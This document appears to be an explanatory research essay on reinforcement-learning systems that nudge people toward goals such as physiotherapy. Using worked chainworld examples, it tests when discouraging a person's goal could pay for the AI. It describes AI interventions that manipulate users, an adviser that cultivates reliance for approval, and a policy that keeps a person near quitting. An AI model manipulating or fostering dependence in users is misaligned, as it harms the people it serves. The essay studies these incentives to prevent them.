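# Can harming a person's goal be optimal for an AI? Harmful interventions in discounted human-AI decision models

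## A person with a goal and an AI that can influence their choices

Some AI systems help people do things they have already decided to do, such as finishing an online course or keeping up an exercise plan. The person does the work, and the system influences their choices through reminders, encouragement or small rewards. Designers typically build such a system to maximise a numerical reward that goes up when the person succeeds. But the system's interventions can also discourage the person, which raises the question of whether it could ever get more reward by pushing them away from their goal than by leaving them alone.

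A physiotherapy app is a simple example. A patient with an injured shoulder has said that they want full use of it back, which is their intended goal. Every day they either do their exercises or skip them. Patients skip because the exercises are unpleasant now and the recovery is weeks away. The app can send a message that makes the recovery feel closer. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reminder that therapy will let the patient return to a favourite sport. The app could also send a message that emphasises how sore the shoulder will be tonight. There is some evidence that messages influence patients. In a randomised trial, push notifications increased adherence to home exercises after whiplash injury (Barun, Divić and colleagues, 2024, *Mobile App Intervention Increases Adherence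 to Home Exercise Program After Whiplash Injury*). The trial tested encouraging messages, so it doesn't show how strongly discouraging ones would work.

The designer of a planning system specifies a reward rather than individual actions, and the system searches for the course of action that collects the most reward. An app built this way could discourage a patient even though no sensible designer would tell it to. To calculate whether it would, we need a model of how the patient decides and how the app plans.

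### Planning, rewards and discounting

The standard model of step-by-step choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, which are the situations the decision-maker can be in, and a set of actions. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function R assigns a number to what happens at each step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks future rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the present state and action, not on the route that led there.

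Discounting multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ once for every step until it arrives, so a reward of r that is k steps away is worth γ^k × r today. A reward of 10 three steps away is worth 2.16 with a discount factor of 0.6 and 7.29 with a discount factor of 0.9. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes* (2024), a chapter of course notes, gives two interpretations of discounting. One is the present value of money, which is more useful today than next week. The other is that the process stops with probability 1 − γ at every step, so the discounted sum is the expected total reward before it stops. The expected lifetime is then 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 2.5 steps for a discount factor of 0.6 and 10 for 0.9.

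A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The value of a state under a policy π is the expected discounted sum of all rewards from that state onward, and it obeys a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ × Σ T(s, π(s), s′) × V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. An optimal policy is one whose value is at least as high as that of any other policy in every state. When the process has no fixed end date, at least one optimal policy is stationary, meaning that it always assigns the same action to the same state. Small problems can be solved by hand by starting at the end, where values are known, and working backwards, choosing the best action at each step.

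### An AI whose environment contains a person

Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) put one such model inside another in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*. They call the framework Behavior Model Reinforcement Learning (BMRL). Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which a program learns a policy from the rewards that follow its actions. They call tasks "frictionful" when they require sustained effort with little immediate gratification.

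The inner MDP belongs to the person. It includes a goal state (the healed shoulder) and a disengagement state, in which the person has given up on the goal. Both are absorbing, meaning that a person who enters one stays there. The framework assumes the person plans perfectly in this MDP, so it attributes skipped exercises to the MDP's parameters rather than to poor planning. If a patient's discount factor is very low, a recovery two months away has little value to them now, and their optimal plan is to skip. Another patient may skip because the exercises feel dreadful. Nofshin and colleagues call such parameters "maladapted", meaning that even the optimal policy never reaches the person's stated goal. The planning need not be conscious. A person may be unaware of their short-sightedness, or aware of it but unable to change it, and in both cases outside intervention can help.

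Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, trace discounting to several sources, including impatience and the risk that the reward will not be there to collect. Where that risk is high, they consider a strong preference for the present rational. A patient who has good reason to expect that treatment will be cut off next month is not making a mistake by caring little about the month after. This is a reason not to call heavy discounting a defect, but it need not undermine BMRL, which measures success by the goal the person has named rather than by how patient people ought to be. Nofshin and colleagues accordingly restrict its use to people who already have a long-term goal, which the AI must not change.

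In the outer MDP, the AI is the agent and the person is part of its environment. The AI's state consists of the person's current state and last action. The AI can do nothing or make an intervention, an action that changes how the person decides. Nofshin and colleagues consider interventions on the discount factor and on the burden, the unpleasantness of doing the work. For the discount factor, they suggest episodic future thinking, a guided exercise in which people imagine a future event as if it were happening now. For the burden, they suggest extrinsic rewards such as badges. The chess study *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) distinguishes this approach from others on the grounds that the AI changes the parameters behind the person's choices but leaves the choices themselves to the person.

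Each step runs in a fixed order. The AI observes the person's state and intervenes or does not. The person then solves their MDP with whatever parameters are in force and acts on the solution. The environment moves them to a new state, and the parameters revert. In symbols, the probability that the person takes action a′ and moves from s to s′ after the AI's action i is

π(a′ | s, i) × T(s, a′, s′)

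The AI enters only through the first factor. It can change what the person chooses, never what the choice leads to.

Nofshin and colleagues make the strong assumption that an intervention lasts a single step. They do this to keep the AI's problem tractable, and they acknowledge that in practice people get used to repeated messages, which lose their effect. Oddly, when an intervention raises the person's discount factor, the person also plans as though the higher value were permanent, even though it returns to the old value the next day, after a single action.

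The person knows their own MDP in full and sees the AI's actions, but does not reason about the AI's intentions, so the model needs no game theory. The AI knows which states and actions exist, observes what the person does, and knows its own rewards. It has to infer the transition probabilities and the person's rewards and discount factor from the person's behaviour.

The AI receives a positive reward when the person reaches the goal and a negative one when the person disengages or the AI intervenes. In their simulations, Nofshin and colleagues set these rewards at 1, −50 and −1, with a further −0.5 for any other step, and gave the AI a discount factor of 0.99. The discomfort of the exercises reduces only the patient's rewards, not the AI's.

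### The chainworld

BMRL does not specify the form of the person's MDP. Nofshin and colleagues propose a deliberately small one, the chainworld, in which progress is a line of states s0, s1, …, sN, and sN is the goal. At each step the person can either work, which means doing the behaviour that leads to the goal, or abstain, which means skipping it.

Working imposes a burden r_b, a negative number, and moves the person one place along the chain with probability p_g. Otherwise they stay where they are. Abstaining has no immediate penalty, but the person may slip back one place with probability p_ℓ, which brings a penalty r_ℓ, or disengage with probability p_d. At s0, where they have no progress to lose, the probability of disengaging is p_d0, which is at least as large as p_d. Reaching the goal gives the person a reward r_g. Disengaging also gives a positive reward, r_d, which can be read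 as relief at giving up.

Two policies matter: always work, or always abstain. Nofshin and colleagues show that once working is the better action at some state it remains so at every state nearer the goal, so the person's decision comes down to comparing the values of these two policies. The value of pursuing the goal from state s_n is

V_goal(s_n) = r_g × q^(N−n) + r_b × (1 − q^(N−n)) / (1 − γ), where q = γp_g / (1 − γ(1 − p_g))

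Here q is the average discount for one place of progress. It equals γ when work always succeeds and is smaller when work often fails, because each place then takes longer. The first term is the goal reward multiplied by q once for each place still to go, and the second adds up the burden of the work along the way.

The value of giving up is

V_quit(s_n) = w^n × γp_d0 r_d / (1 − γ(1 − p_d0)) + (γp_d r_d + p_ℓ r_ℓ) × (1 − w^n) / (1 − γ(1 − p_d)), where w = γp_ℓ / (1 − γ(1 − p_d − p_ℓ))

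Here w is the discount for sliding back one place, just as q is the discount for moving forward one place. The first term covers the case where the person slides all the way back to s0 and quits from there, and the second covers losses and disengagement along the way. If the person never loses progress by abstaining, w is zero and the formula reduces to γp_d r_d / (1 − γ(1 − p_d)) at every state past s0.

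Because motivation in this model rises as the goal comes nearer, each person has a human threshold, the last state on the chain at which they still abstain before they start to work. Nofshin (2025), in *Human Models for Planning Behavioral Interventions with Reinforcement Learning*, links this to the goal-gradient hypothesis from psychology, that people try harder the closer they get to a goal. The link makes the chainworld plausible, but Nofshin and colleagues say that nobody has verified it psychologically, and their evidence comes from simulated people. Nofshin describes a language-learning study with real users as still in progress. The model also assumes a constant discount factor, although measured human discounting tends to follow a hyperbolic curve. The model is useful because it is small enough to solve on paper and still has everything the question needs: a goal, a temptation to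 quit, and an AI that can influence the person's choices.

### A patient five steps from recovery

The patient in this example is invented. Their chain runs s0, s1, s2, s3, s4, goal. Working always moves them forward one place. At each step when they abstain, they have a 0.1 chance of disengaging and otherwise stay in place rather than slipping back. Their rewards are 10 for reaching the goal, 1 for disengaging and −1 for each step of work, and their discount factor is 0.6. These values all fall within the ranges from which Nofshin and colleagues drew their simulated people, though some are at the very edge.

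One convention needs stating because the numbers depend on it. The patient pays the cost of work at once, but receives the reward for the goal or for disengagement on arrival, which is one step after the action that led there, and receives it only once. At s4, then, working costs 1 now and brings 10 one step later:

V_goal(s4) = −1 + 0.6 × 10 = 5

Working backwards gives a value of −1 + 0.6 × 5 = 2 at s3, −1 + 0.6 × 2 = 0.2 at s2, and −1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = −0.88 at s1. Giving up has the same value D in every state, since a patient who abstains stays in the same state. With probability 0.1 the patient disengages and receives 1, and with probability 0.9 they are in the same position again, so D = 0.6 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × D), which gives D = 0.06/0.46 ≈ 0.13.

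At s2, working is worth 0.20 to the patient, compared with 0.13 for abstaining and about 0.17 for taking one day off and starting tomorrow. At s1, working is worth much less than abstaining. The human threshold is therefore s1, meaning that without intervention this patient works from s2 onward and abstains before that.

Now let the AI have two interventions, one that raises the patient's discount factor to 0.8 for a step and one that lowers it to 0.4. The same calculation gives the value of pursuing the goal at each state, with the value of giving up beside it:

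| Discount factor | s0 | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | Giving up | Works from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.55 | −1.37 | −0.92 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.06 | s3 |
| 0.6 | −1.53 | −0.88 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 0.13 | s2 |
| 0.8 | −0.08 | 1.14 | 2.68 | 4.60 | 7.00 | 0.29 | s1 |

Raising the discount factor moves the threshold back to s0, and lowering it moves the threshold up to s2. Each intervention therefore changes the person's choice in exactly one state.

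At s1, the encouraging message raises the patient's chance of recovery from 0 to 1. Without it, they abstain every day until they disengage, which is certain to happen eventually. With it, they work for one step and reach s2, where they continue without help at their ordinary discount factor. At s0, the same message doesn't change the patient's choice, because they still prefer to abstain at a discount factor of 0.8 and would need one of about 0.83 to start working.

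At s2, the discouraging message makes a patient who was about to work abstain for a step instead. Nine times in ten, the patient is still at s2 afterwards and goes on to reach the goal if the AI then leaves them alone. In the remaining cases, they never reach it. The message lowers the chance of recovery from 1 to 0.9, so it is a harmful intervention, meaning one that lowers the person's chance of reaching the intended goal compared with doing nothing at that step. The message has no effect elsewhere on the chain, because the patient is either already abstaining or close enough to the goal to work regardless.

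Under the definition, only the patient's stated goal determines whether an intervention is helpful or harmful, which is a contestable choice. At s1, with the patient's everyday discount factor, working is worth −0.88 and giving up is worth 0.13. The helpful message therefore persuades them to do something they would ordinarily count as a loss, although they would count it as a gain with a discount factor of 0.8. Relying on what the patient said they wanted avoids having to decide which of the two valuations should count as theirs.

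An intervention can also work by changing the burden of work. Halving it, from −1 to −0.5, gets the patient started at s1, and raising it to −1.5 stops them at s2. The discount factor has to rise from 0.6 to about 0.74 to start the patient at s1, but only has to fall to 0.59 to stop them at s2. This difference is partly due to the chosen numbers, but something like it will hold for anyone who has only just crossed their threshold, because a clumsy message is enough to push them back below it. Nofshin and colleagues allow for interventions that backfire in this way, and prove that in the chainworld the AI does best never to use them.

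The AI in the example receives a reward of 10 when the patient reaches the goal and −5 when the patient disengages, both on arrival. Each intervention carries an immediate penalty of 1, whichever way it pushes the patient. The AI's discount factor is 0.9, and for now we assume it knows all the patient's parameters, which the AI in BMRL would have to learn. The patient and the AI get the same reward for recovery, but quitting gives the patient a small positive reward, and only the patient bears the effort of the exercises. Three steps from the goal, the recovery reward is worth 7.29 to the AI and 2.16 to the patient, before subtracting that effort.

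## How to test whether a harmful intervention pays

Whether harming the patient's goal could be the AI's best move depends partly on what counts as harm. Someone who calls an intervention harmful might mean that it:

- moves one of the person's decision parameters the wrong way, for example by lowering their discount factor or making the work feel more burdensome
- makes the person abstain at this step when they would otherwise have worked
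- lowers the chance that the person reaches the intended goal
- leaves the person worse off by their own valuation, using their own rewards and discount factor

For the patient five steps from recovery, these four meanings often give different results. In the table below, the AI sends one message and then leaves the patient alone. Each arrow goes from the outcome if the AI does nothing to the outcome if it sends the message.

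| Message | Discount factor | Next action | Chance of recovery | Value to the patient at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging, at s1 | 0.6 → 0.8 | abstain → work | 0 → 1 | 0.13 → −0.88 |
| Discouraging, at s2 | 0.6 → 0.4 | work → abstain | 1 → 0.9 | 0.20 → 0.17 |
| Discouraging, at s3 | 0.6 → 0.4 | work → work | 1 → 1 | 2.00 → 2.00 |

The discouraging message at s2 is harmful in every sense. At s3, the same message only lowers the discount factor. The encouraging message at s1 is harmful only by the patient's own valuation.

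### Which kind of harm to measure

Before anyone receives a message, a designer can judge it by the parameter it is meant to change. Nofshin and colleagues do this when they define a "negative effect world" as a chainworld in which the AI's intervention lowers the discount factor or increases the burden. This approach fits the intuition that trying to demoralise a patient is wrong even if the patient is unaffected. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, allows for that intuition by separating process harm from outcome harm. It uses the frequency of manipulative cues in a model's messages as a proxy for process harm. For outcome harm, it measures how much the messages sway people compared with a control group who read static information cards.

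Nobody can observe a discount factor directly. Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, asked people to recall personal memories before choosing between sooner and later rewards. In their first experiment, this reduced discounting on one common measure but not on another. Two standard measures can therefore give different answers about whether a parameter changed at all, which makes them a weak basis for classifying messages.

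Whether the patient exercised today is much easier to observe. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) also defines nudges by their effect on actions, as policies that make people more likely to choose one action and less likely to choose any other. It adds that a nudge's effect on welfare depends on the context. For example, Nofshin and colleagues describe a variant of their model in which every exercise session adds fatigue, a rest day reduces it, and a person who reaches the limit disengages. A patient who is one session short of that limit, but several short of recovery, is better off resting, so a message that persuades them to skip the session improves their chances of recovery even though it reduces their exercise that day.

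Using the patient's own valuation avoids overruling them. They may have good reasons for caring little about the distant future, and they are the one doing the exercises. Oddly, though, the encouraging message at s1 lowers the value by about 1.01, while the discouraging message at s2 lowers it by only 0.03. Under this definition as it stands, any limit on harm strict enough to rule out the discouraging message would also rule out the encouraging one.

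One response is to value the patient's prospects with a different discount factor. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, separates the discount factor that drives a person's choices from the one an evaluator uses to judge the results. For an evaluator who uses 0.8, the encouraging message raises the value of the patient's prospects from 0.29 to 1.14. But Zhu also argues that no data about a person's choices or brain can determine which welfare criterion is right, so someone has to justify the choice of 0.8.

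Economists have met this problem in people who give extra weight to the present. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) acknowledges that there is no agreed criterion and argues for "long-run utility", which values a person's prospects without that extra weight, as the person would have valued them from a distance. Suppose the patient counts everything in the future at 0.6 of its full value, however far away it is. At s2, working today is then worth 3.80 to them and starting tomorrow 3.84, so they put it off, and tomorrow they face the same choice again. Without the 0.6, working today is worth 7 and waiting a day is worth 6.4, so encouragement would be a gain. Long-run utility doesn't help with the patient in the main example, who discounts every step by the same 0.6. Their long-run utility is just their ordinary valuation, so encouragement at s1 still counts as a loss. *Putting Context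 into Preference Aggregation* (2026), which treats a person over time as a series of selves with conflicting interests, criticises long-run utility in this case. When a person puts no extra weight on today, long-run utility equals the utility of their first self, and using that to measure total welfare violates the paper's version of the Pareto criterion, which takes every self's perspective into account.

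The choice is even harder when the AI changes how people value things. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. She later asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. They call a situation normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by every valuation the person could come to hold. They compared eight objectives for such situations and found that each either led to undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical.

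The definition used here, a lower chance of reaching the intended goal, avoids most of this because it relies on the goal the patient named. A trial can estimate the effect by comparing recovery rates with and without the message. Each intervention gets a single number, so the ranking is also consistent. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) instead measures harm person by person against what would have happened otherwise. Sawant and Stensrud's *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) shows that this method can rank three tuberculosis treatments in a circle.

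The definition ignores how much effort recovery takes and how long it takes, so a message that postponed recovery by a month without making it less likely would not count as harmful. It also measures harm against a goal the person may have outgrown. Carroll and colleagues warn of this problem in systems that evaluate everything by a person's initial preferences. The definition is still the best fit for a person who came to the AI with a goal and hasn't withdrawn it.

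The definition applies only if the AI's later behaviour is the same in both cases. Sending the discouraging message at s2 once lowers the chance of recovery to 0.9, but sending it every day lowers the chance to zero.

### The AI's comparison

An intervention i has an immediate cost c_i and leaves the person working with probability p_i. What follows depends on whether they worked, so the AI has two continuation values to compare:

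W(s) = Σ T(s, work, s′) × [r(s′) + V(s′)]

A(s) = Σ T(s, abstain, s′) × [r(s′) + V(s′)]

Here r(s′) is the AI's reward on arrival in s′, and V(s′) is the value of acting optimally from there. By the Bellman equation, the value of the intervention is

Q(s, i) = −c_i + γ × [p_i × W(s) + (1 − p_i) × A(s)]

where γ is the AI's discount factor, not the person's. Now take a person who would work if left alone, and a message with cost c that makes them abstain. Doing nothing is worth γW(s) to the AI and the message is worth −c + γA(s). The message therefore pays only if

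**γ × (A(s) − W(s)) > c**

The subtraction is this simple because the message's effect lasts only one step. W and A are the same whether or not the AI sent the message, and only their probabilities change. The patient's own rewards and discount factor affect the result only through what the patient does, so it makes no difference to this AI that encouragement at s1 is a loss by the patient's valuation.

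*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* uses a similar subtraction to decide when to help a chess player. The gain from overriding a move is the value of the new move minus the value of letting the player choose, assuming the player continues alone afterwards. This is exact if the assistant can intervene only once, and approximate otherwise. The test above needs no approximation because V already includes the AI's best future interventions.

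At s2, a patient who works moves to s3, two steps from the goal, and needs no more help. The AI's reward of 10 is then worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, which is W. A patient who abstains is still at s2 with probability 0.9, which is worth 7.29 to the AI, and disengages with probability 0.1, which brings −5. So A = 0.9 × 7.29 − 0.1 × 5 ≈ 6.06, and the left-hand side of the test is

0.9 × (6.06 − 8.1) ≈ −1.84

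The AI loses 1.84 by discouraging the patient even if sending the message carries no penalty, and 2.84 if the penalty is 1. About 0.73 of the 1.84 comes from the delay and the other 1.11 from the risk of disengagement. So this AI would have a reason not to delay the patient even if a skipped session carried no risk of disengagement.

This calculation assumes that the AI leaves the patient alone at s2 from the next day on. A standard result about MDPs justifies this assumption: if no single departure from a policy improves on it in any state, no series of departures does either. For example, discouraging the patient every day until they quit would be worth −7.63 to the AI, compared with 7.29 for leaving them alone.

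### When a message only shifts the odds

Real messages rarely flip a decision outright. If a message lowers the probability of working from p_0 to p_i, the same subtraction gives

**γ × (p_0 − p_i) × (A(s) − W(s)) > c**

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who follows an AI adviser's message with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. If the patient at s2 follows the discouraging message three times in ten, the AI's loss before the cost of the message shrinks from 1.84 to 0.55. A lower chance of compliance reduces the size of the AI's gain or loss without changing its sign, but the cost of sending the message stays the same. For harm to benefit the AI at a message cost of 1, abstaining would have to be worth 1.11 more to the AI than working if the message always succeeds, and 3.70 more if it succeeds three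 times in ten.

People may also be inconsistent without any message. In one robustness experiment, Nofshin and colleagues simulate people who choose by a softmax rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q/ε), where Q is the action's value to the person and ε is the amount of noise. At their higher noise level of 0.2, the patient at s2 would work only 54% of the time, because working is barely better than taking a day off. The discouraging message would reduce that to about 1%. The test has the same form for a patient who sometimes skips sessions anyway, but W and A need to be recalculated.

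### What has to be true for harm to pay

A discouraging message has to change what the person does. An AI could be much better off if the patient quit and still have no reason to send the message, because the patient at s3 would ignore it. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) similarly argues that an earlier definition overstates an agent's incentives in causal models. That definition credited the agent with an incentive whenever it would gain from being able to set a variable at will, even if it could not feasibly do so.

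The AI also has to be better off when the person doesn't progress, meaning that A is larger than W. This condition matters most because no discount factor or probability can make a negative A − W positive. At s2 the difference is −2.04, and it would have to rise above 1.11 before discouragement was worthwhile at a cost of 1.

Help and harm can therefore never both be better than doing nothing in the same state. Help raises the probability of working, which is worthwhile only if W is larger than A. Harm is worthwhile only if A is larger. So if a harmful message is better than doing nothing, it is also better than every encouraging message. It then has to be compared only with other harmful messages, which may carry a smaller penalty or be more effective.

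The discounted value of the later gain must then exceed the AI's immediate loss from sending the message. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 2 that arrives after six steps is worth 1.06 today, just enough to offset a loss of 1. After seven steps it is worth 0.96, which isn't enough.

Oberman derives a threshold of this kind for an adviser that earns approval from its user. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less useful one that makes the user more reliant on it. Oberman treats growing reliance as a harm because it reduces what the user can still secure by their own choices. The less useful message costs the adviser c in approval now. Starting from no reliance, it raises reliance by η, and each unit of reliance brings α in extra approval in every later round. If reliance never fades, the extra approval is worth γαη / (1 − γ), which exceeds c when

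γ > c / (αη + c)

With c = 0.1, α = 1 and η = 0.01, the threshold discount factor is about 0.909. An adviser with a discount factor of 0.9 would therefore answer the question, while one with 0.95 would cultivate reliance. Unlike the messages in the chainworld, cultivating reliance has effects that last beyond the current step, so a small gain per round can make it worthwhile.

Finally, the penalty for intervening has to be small enough. A designer can always block harmful interventions by raising it, but a penalty that covers every intervention equally also applies to helpful ones.

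### Ties

If intervening carries no penalty, an intervention that changes nothing is worth as much to the AI as doing nothing. At s3, leaving the patient alone and sending them a discouraging message without penalty are both worth 8.1, so both are optimal. Nofshin and colleagues rule this out by making the reward for intervening strictly negative. In their proof, they suppose that an optimal policy intervenes on someone who would work anyway. The intervention can't improve that person's progress, so it could match doing nothing only if it carried no penalty, which contradicts the assumption that the reward for intervening is negative.

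When silence and discouragement tie at s3, the patient recovers either way, but this depends on the AI having an accurate model of the patient. A message that lowers the discount factor to 0.4 has no effect there, while one that lowers it to 0.37 stops the patient from working. An AI that is indifferent between silence and discouragement has no reason to keep the discount factor safely above the level at which the patient stops.

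Some ties between actions can lead to harm even if the model is perfect. An AI with a discount factor of 0 gives no weight to anything after the current step, so if its interventions carry no penalty, all of them are equally good. Discouraging the patient at s2 is then optimal, although it lowers their chance of recovery. Either a very small penalty for each intervention or an explicit rule that the AI stays silent when indifferent breaks both kinds of tie in favour of doing nothing.

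## A model in which harm never pays

A discouraging message can benefit the AI only if the AI is better off when the person abstains than when they work. This never happens under the rewards that Nofshin and colleagues give the AI in the chainworld. They derive this from a more general theorem about where on the chain the AI should intervene. The result holds for the patient five steps from recovery. But the published proof assumes that a lower discount factor makes people less willing to work, and it makes some people in the chainworld more willing.

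### Where the AI intervenes

The person's threshold is t_0 when the AI does nothing, t_γ when it changes the discount factor, and t_b when it changes the burden. An intervention helps only where it lowers the threshold enough that a person who would have abstained works instead. Therefore, neither intervention can get the person to work in states below the smallest of the three thresholds, t_min. For our patient, t_0 is s1, and the encouraging message and the halved burden each lower the threshold to s0.

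An AI that can help a person reach a goal may still do better by not helping. Nofshin and colleagues define an AI threshold, t_AI, as the last state at which the AI would rather let the person disengage than make the interventions needed to reach the goal. Suppose a stronger message raised our patient's discount factor to 0.85, which is enough to get them working even at s0. The AI would have to send it twice to a patient at s0, because the patient also needs help at s1. Letting the patient disengage is worth −2.37 to the AI. If each message reduces the AI's reward by 1, the AI helps in both states. If each reduces it by 5, helping is worth 1.56 at s1 but −3.60 at s0, so the AI helps a patient at s1 and lets one at s0 disengage.

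Theorem 5.4 of the paper combines these thresholds into a policy. The last column applies this policy to our patient, with the cost of the ordinary encouraging message set to 1.

| Where the person is | What the AI does | Our patient |
|---|---|---|
| Up to t_min | Nothing, because no intervention gets them to work | s0 |
| Past t_min, up to t_AI | Nothing, because help costs more than it is worth | no state |
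| Past t_AI and an intervention's own threshold, up to t_0 | Uses that intervention, or the cheaper one if both work | s1 |
| Past t_0 | Nothing, because they work anyway | s2, s3, s4 |

Nofshin and colleagues call this a three-window policy. In the first window the AI cannot usefully help, in the second it intervenes, and in the third the person doesn't need it. Any of the windows can be empty, and their positions vary a lot between people. For someone with a discount factor of 0.1 and a burden of −2, they find that the AI should intervene only at s4, one step from the goal. If the burden is −0.3 instead, the AI should intervene from s0 to s3 and leave the last step to the person.

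### The proof, window by window

Up to t_min, the person abstains whatever the AI does. They may slip further from the goal, and they eventually disengage. Intervening would affect only the AI's costs, so the AI's best choice is not to intervene.

Past t_0, the person works without help, so, as in the earlier argument about ties, a message can't improve their progress and carries a penalty. This part of the theorem rules out harm, as a slightly more general argument shows. The AI gets a positive reward only when the person recovers. A person past t_0 works at every step until they recover, so silence brings that reward as early as possible. Any plan that includes a message incurs a penalty without bringing the reward sooner. At s2, for example, silence is worth 7.29 to the AI, and no combination of messages, helpful or harmful, could be worth more.

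Between t_min and t_0, the person works only if the AI intervenes. Nofshin and colleagues compare two plans: intervene at every step until the person can continue alone, or never intervene and let them disengage. The AI threshold marks where the better plan changes. Their printed formula for the first plan mistakenly subtracts a message penalty at every remaining step, including those the person would take unaided. With a penalty of 3 per message, the AI would give up on our patient at s1 if it followed the formula, although helping would be worth 3.56 to it. The theorem doesn't depend on the formula.

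More seriously, the comparison leaves out a third plan, keeping the person where they are. Suppose the chain has 20 steps and the person works only after a message. Messages succeed everywhere except at s0. Each time the person abstains, they slip back one place, and if they abstain at s0, they quit. The AI's penalty for disengagement is 50, as in the paper's simulations, and its other rewards are the same as in our example. From s1, giving up on the person is worth −40.5, and sending 19 messages in a row until they recover is worth −7.30. Alternating between a message at s1 and silence at s2, which lets them slip back to s1, does better at −5.26, because the AI then incurs the penalty for sending a message only every other day.

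The best policy therefore keeps this person indefinitely close to quitting, so the theorem is false as stated. The AI in this example withholds help, though, and its messages never discourage anyone. The argument about people past t_0 still holds.

### When two models of a person are equivalent

Nofshin and colleagues wanted the three-window theorem in order to find out when an AI can plan with a simple model of a person instead of a complicated one. They call two models AI-equivalent if the AI's optimal policy is the same in both once the states and actions of one are matched to those of the other. The people in the two models need not have the same rewards or even behave alike.

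By Theorem 5.5, any model of a person that leads to a three-window policy has an equivalent chainworld. The proof uses a chainworld with no reward for quitting, no lost progress and no chance of disengaging. Giving up is then worth 0, so at a given discount factor the threshold depends only on how large the goal reward is relative to the burden. On our patient's chain, with a discount factor of 0.6 and a burden of −1, any goal reward between about 9.1 and 16.8 puts the threshold at s1. The other two thresholds can then be put wherever they are needed by choosing the sizes of the two interventions' effects.

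Our patient's goal reward of 10 is within that range. If we left the temptation to quit out of their model, the AI's policy would stay the same. Other equivalent models describe people whose risk of disengaging shrinks as they approach the goal. They also include models of people whose progress has several dimensions, such as joint strength and the ability to do daily tasks, provided that these reduce to a single distance from the goal.

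### Interventions that backfire

Nofshin and colleagues also compare the chainworld with negative effect worlds, in which an intervention lowers the discount factor or increases the burden. They state in Theorem C.2 that every negative effect world has an equivalent chainworld. In the main text, they go further and describe this chainworld as one in which the intervention has no effect. They treat the case as settled by theory and report no simulations of it.

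The proof is short:

1. The three-window policy has the AI intervene only between t_min and t_0.
2. An intervention with a negative effect moves the threshold towards the goal, so t_γ and t_b are both larger than t_0.
3. The smallest threshold is therefore the one without intervention, so t_min = t_0.
4. No states lie between t_min and t_0, so the AI does nothing anywhere.

We can check this in the patient example by letting the AI send only the discouraging message, which moves the threshold from s1 to s2. Then t_min = t_0 = s1. For each state, the table compares the AI's value from staying silent with its value from sending the message once and then staying silent.

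| State | Without the message | With the message | Value of silence | Value of sending it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | abstains | abstains | −2.37 | −3.37 |
| s1 | abstains | abstains | −2.37 | −3.37 |
| s2 | works | abstains | 7.29 | 4.45 |
| s3 | works | works | 8.10 | 7.10 |
| s4 | works | works | 9.00 | 8.00 |

Silence is better in every state because sending the message lowers the AI's payoff by 1, and at s2 it also causes the loss of 1.84 calculated earlier.

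### Repairing the proof

Nofshin and colleagues define a negative effect world as one in which at least one intervention backfires, but their proof covers only the case where both do. Suppose the AI can send our patient the discouraging message or award a badge that halves the burden. The message moves the threshold to s2 and the badge moves it to s0, so t_min is s0 and the intervention window contains s1. In s1 the AI awards the badge, for a value of 5.56. The theorem correctly predicts that the AI never sends the harmful message, but wrongly predicts that it never intervenes. The policy still has three windows, so an equivalent chainworld exists.

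The strict inequality in the second step is also too strong, because a negative effect can be too small to move the threshold. For example, lowering our patient's discount factor from 0.6 to 0.595 leaves the threshold at s1. And if someone already abstains in every state before the goal, their threshold cannot move any closer to it. This error does not affect the result, since t_min equals t_0 whether the other thresholds are larger than t_0 or equal to it.

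For the burden, the second step is correct with that small change. Every plan that involves work gets worse when work becomes more unpleasant, while the value of giving up stays the same. A heavier burden can therefore make someone stop working but can never make them start. (The paper is inconsistent about whether a positive Δ_b, its symbol for the change in burden, means more burden or less, so it is safer to state this in words.)

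Nofshin and colleagues assert the second step for the discount factor without proving it, and it is not true in general. A lower discount factor makes the distant goal matter less, but it also makes everything else in the future matter less, including the relief of quitting.

### A person whom short-sightedness helps

Another invented patient has a chain of the same length. Reaching the goal is worth 10 to them, and disengaging is worth 8. Work always succeeds, and each step of it subtracts 0.5. Whenever they abstain, they slip back one place and immediately lose 0.8, and if they abstain at s0, they disengage. This patient would hate to lose the little progress they have made, but would be very relieved to be done with the programme.

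At s1 the person is four steps from recovery and two steps from having quit. The table shows when each reward arrives under the two plans.

| Plan from s1 | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps later | 3 steps later | 4 steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work until recovery | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 10 |
| Abstain until they quit | −0.8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Advantage of working | 0.3 | −0.5 | −8.5 | −0.5 | 10 |

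The patient works when the discount factor is 0.1, because working is worth −0.55 and abstaining −0.72, but abstains at 0.2, where working is worth −0.61 and abstaining −0.48. At 0.1, the patient is so short-sighted that they mostly compare today's losses, and exercising hurts less than slipping back. The relief of quitting is worth only 0.08. Doubling the discount factor quadruples that to 0.32, which is enough to change the decision. The goal is still too far away to make much difference, since it is worth only 0.016 even at 0.2.

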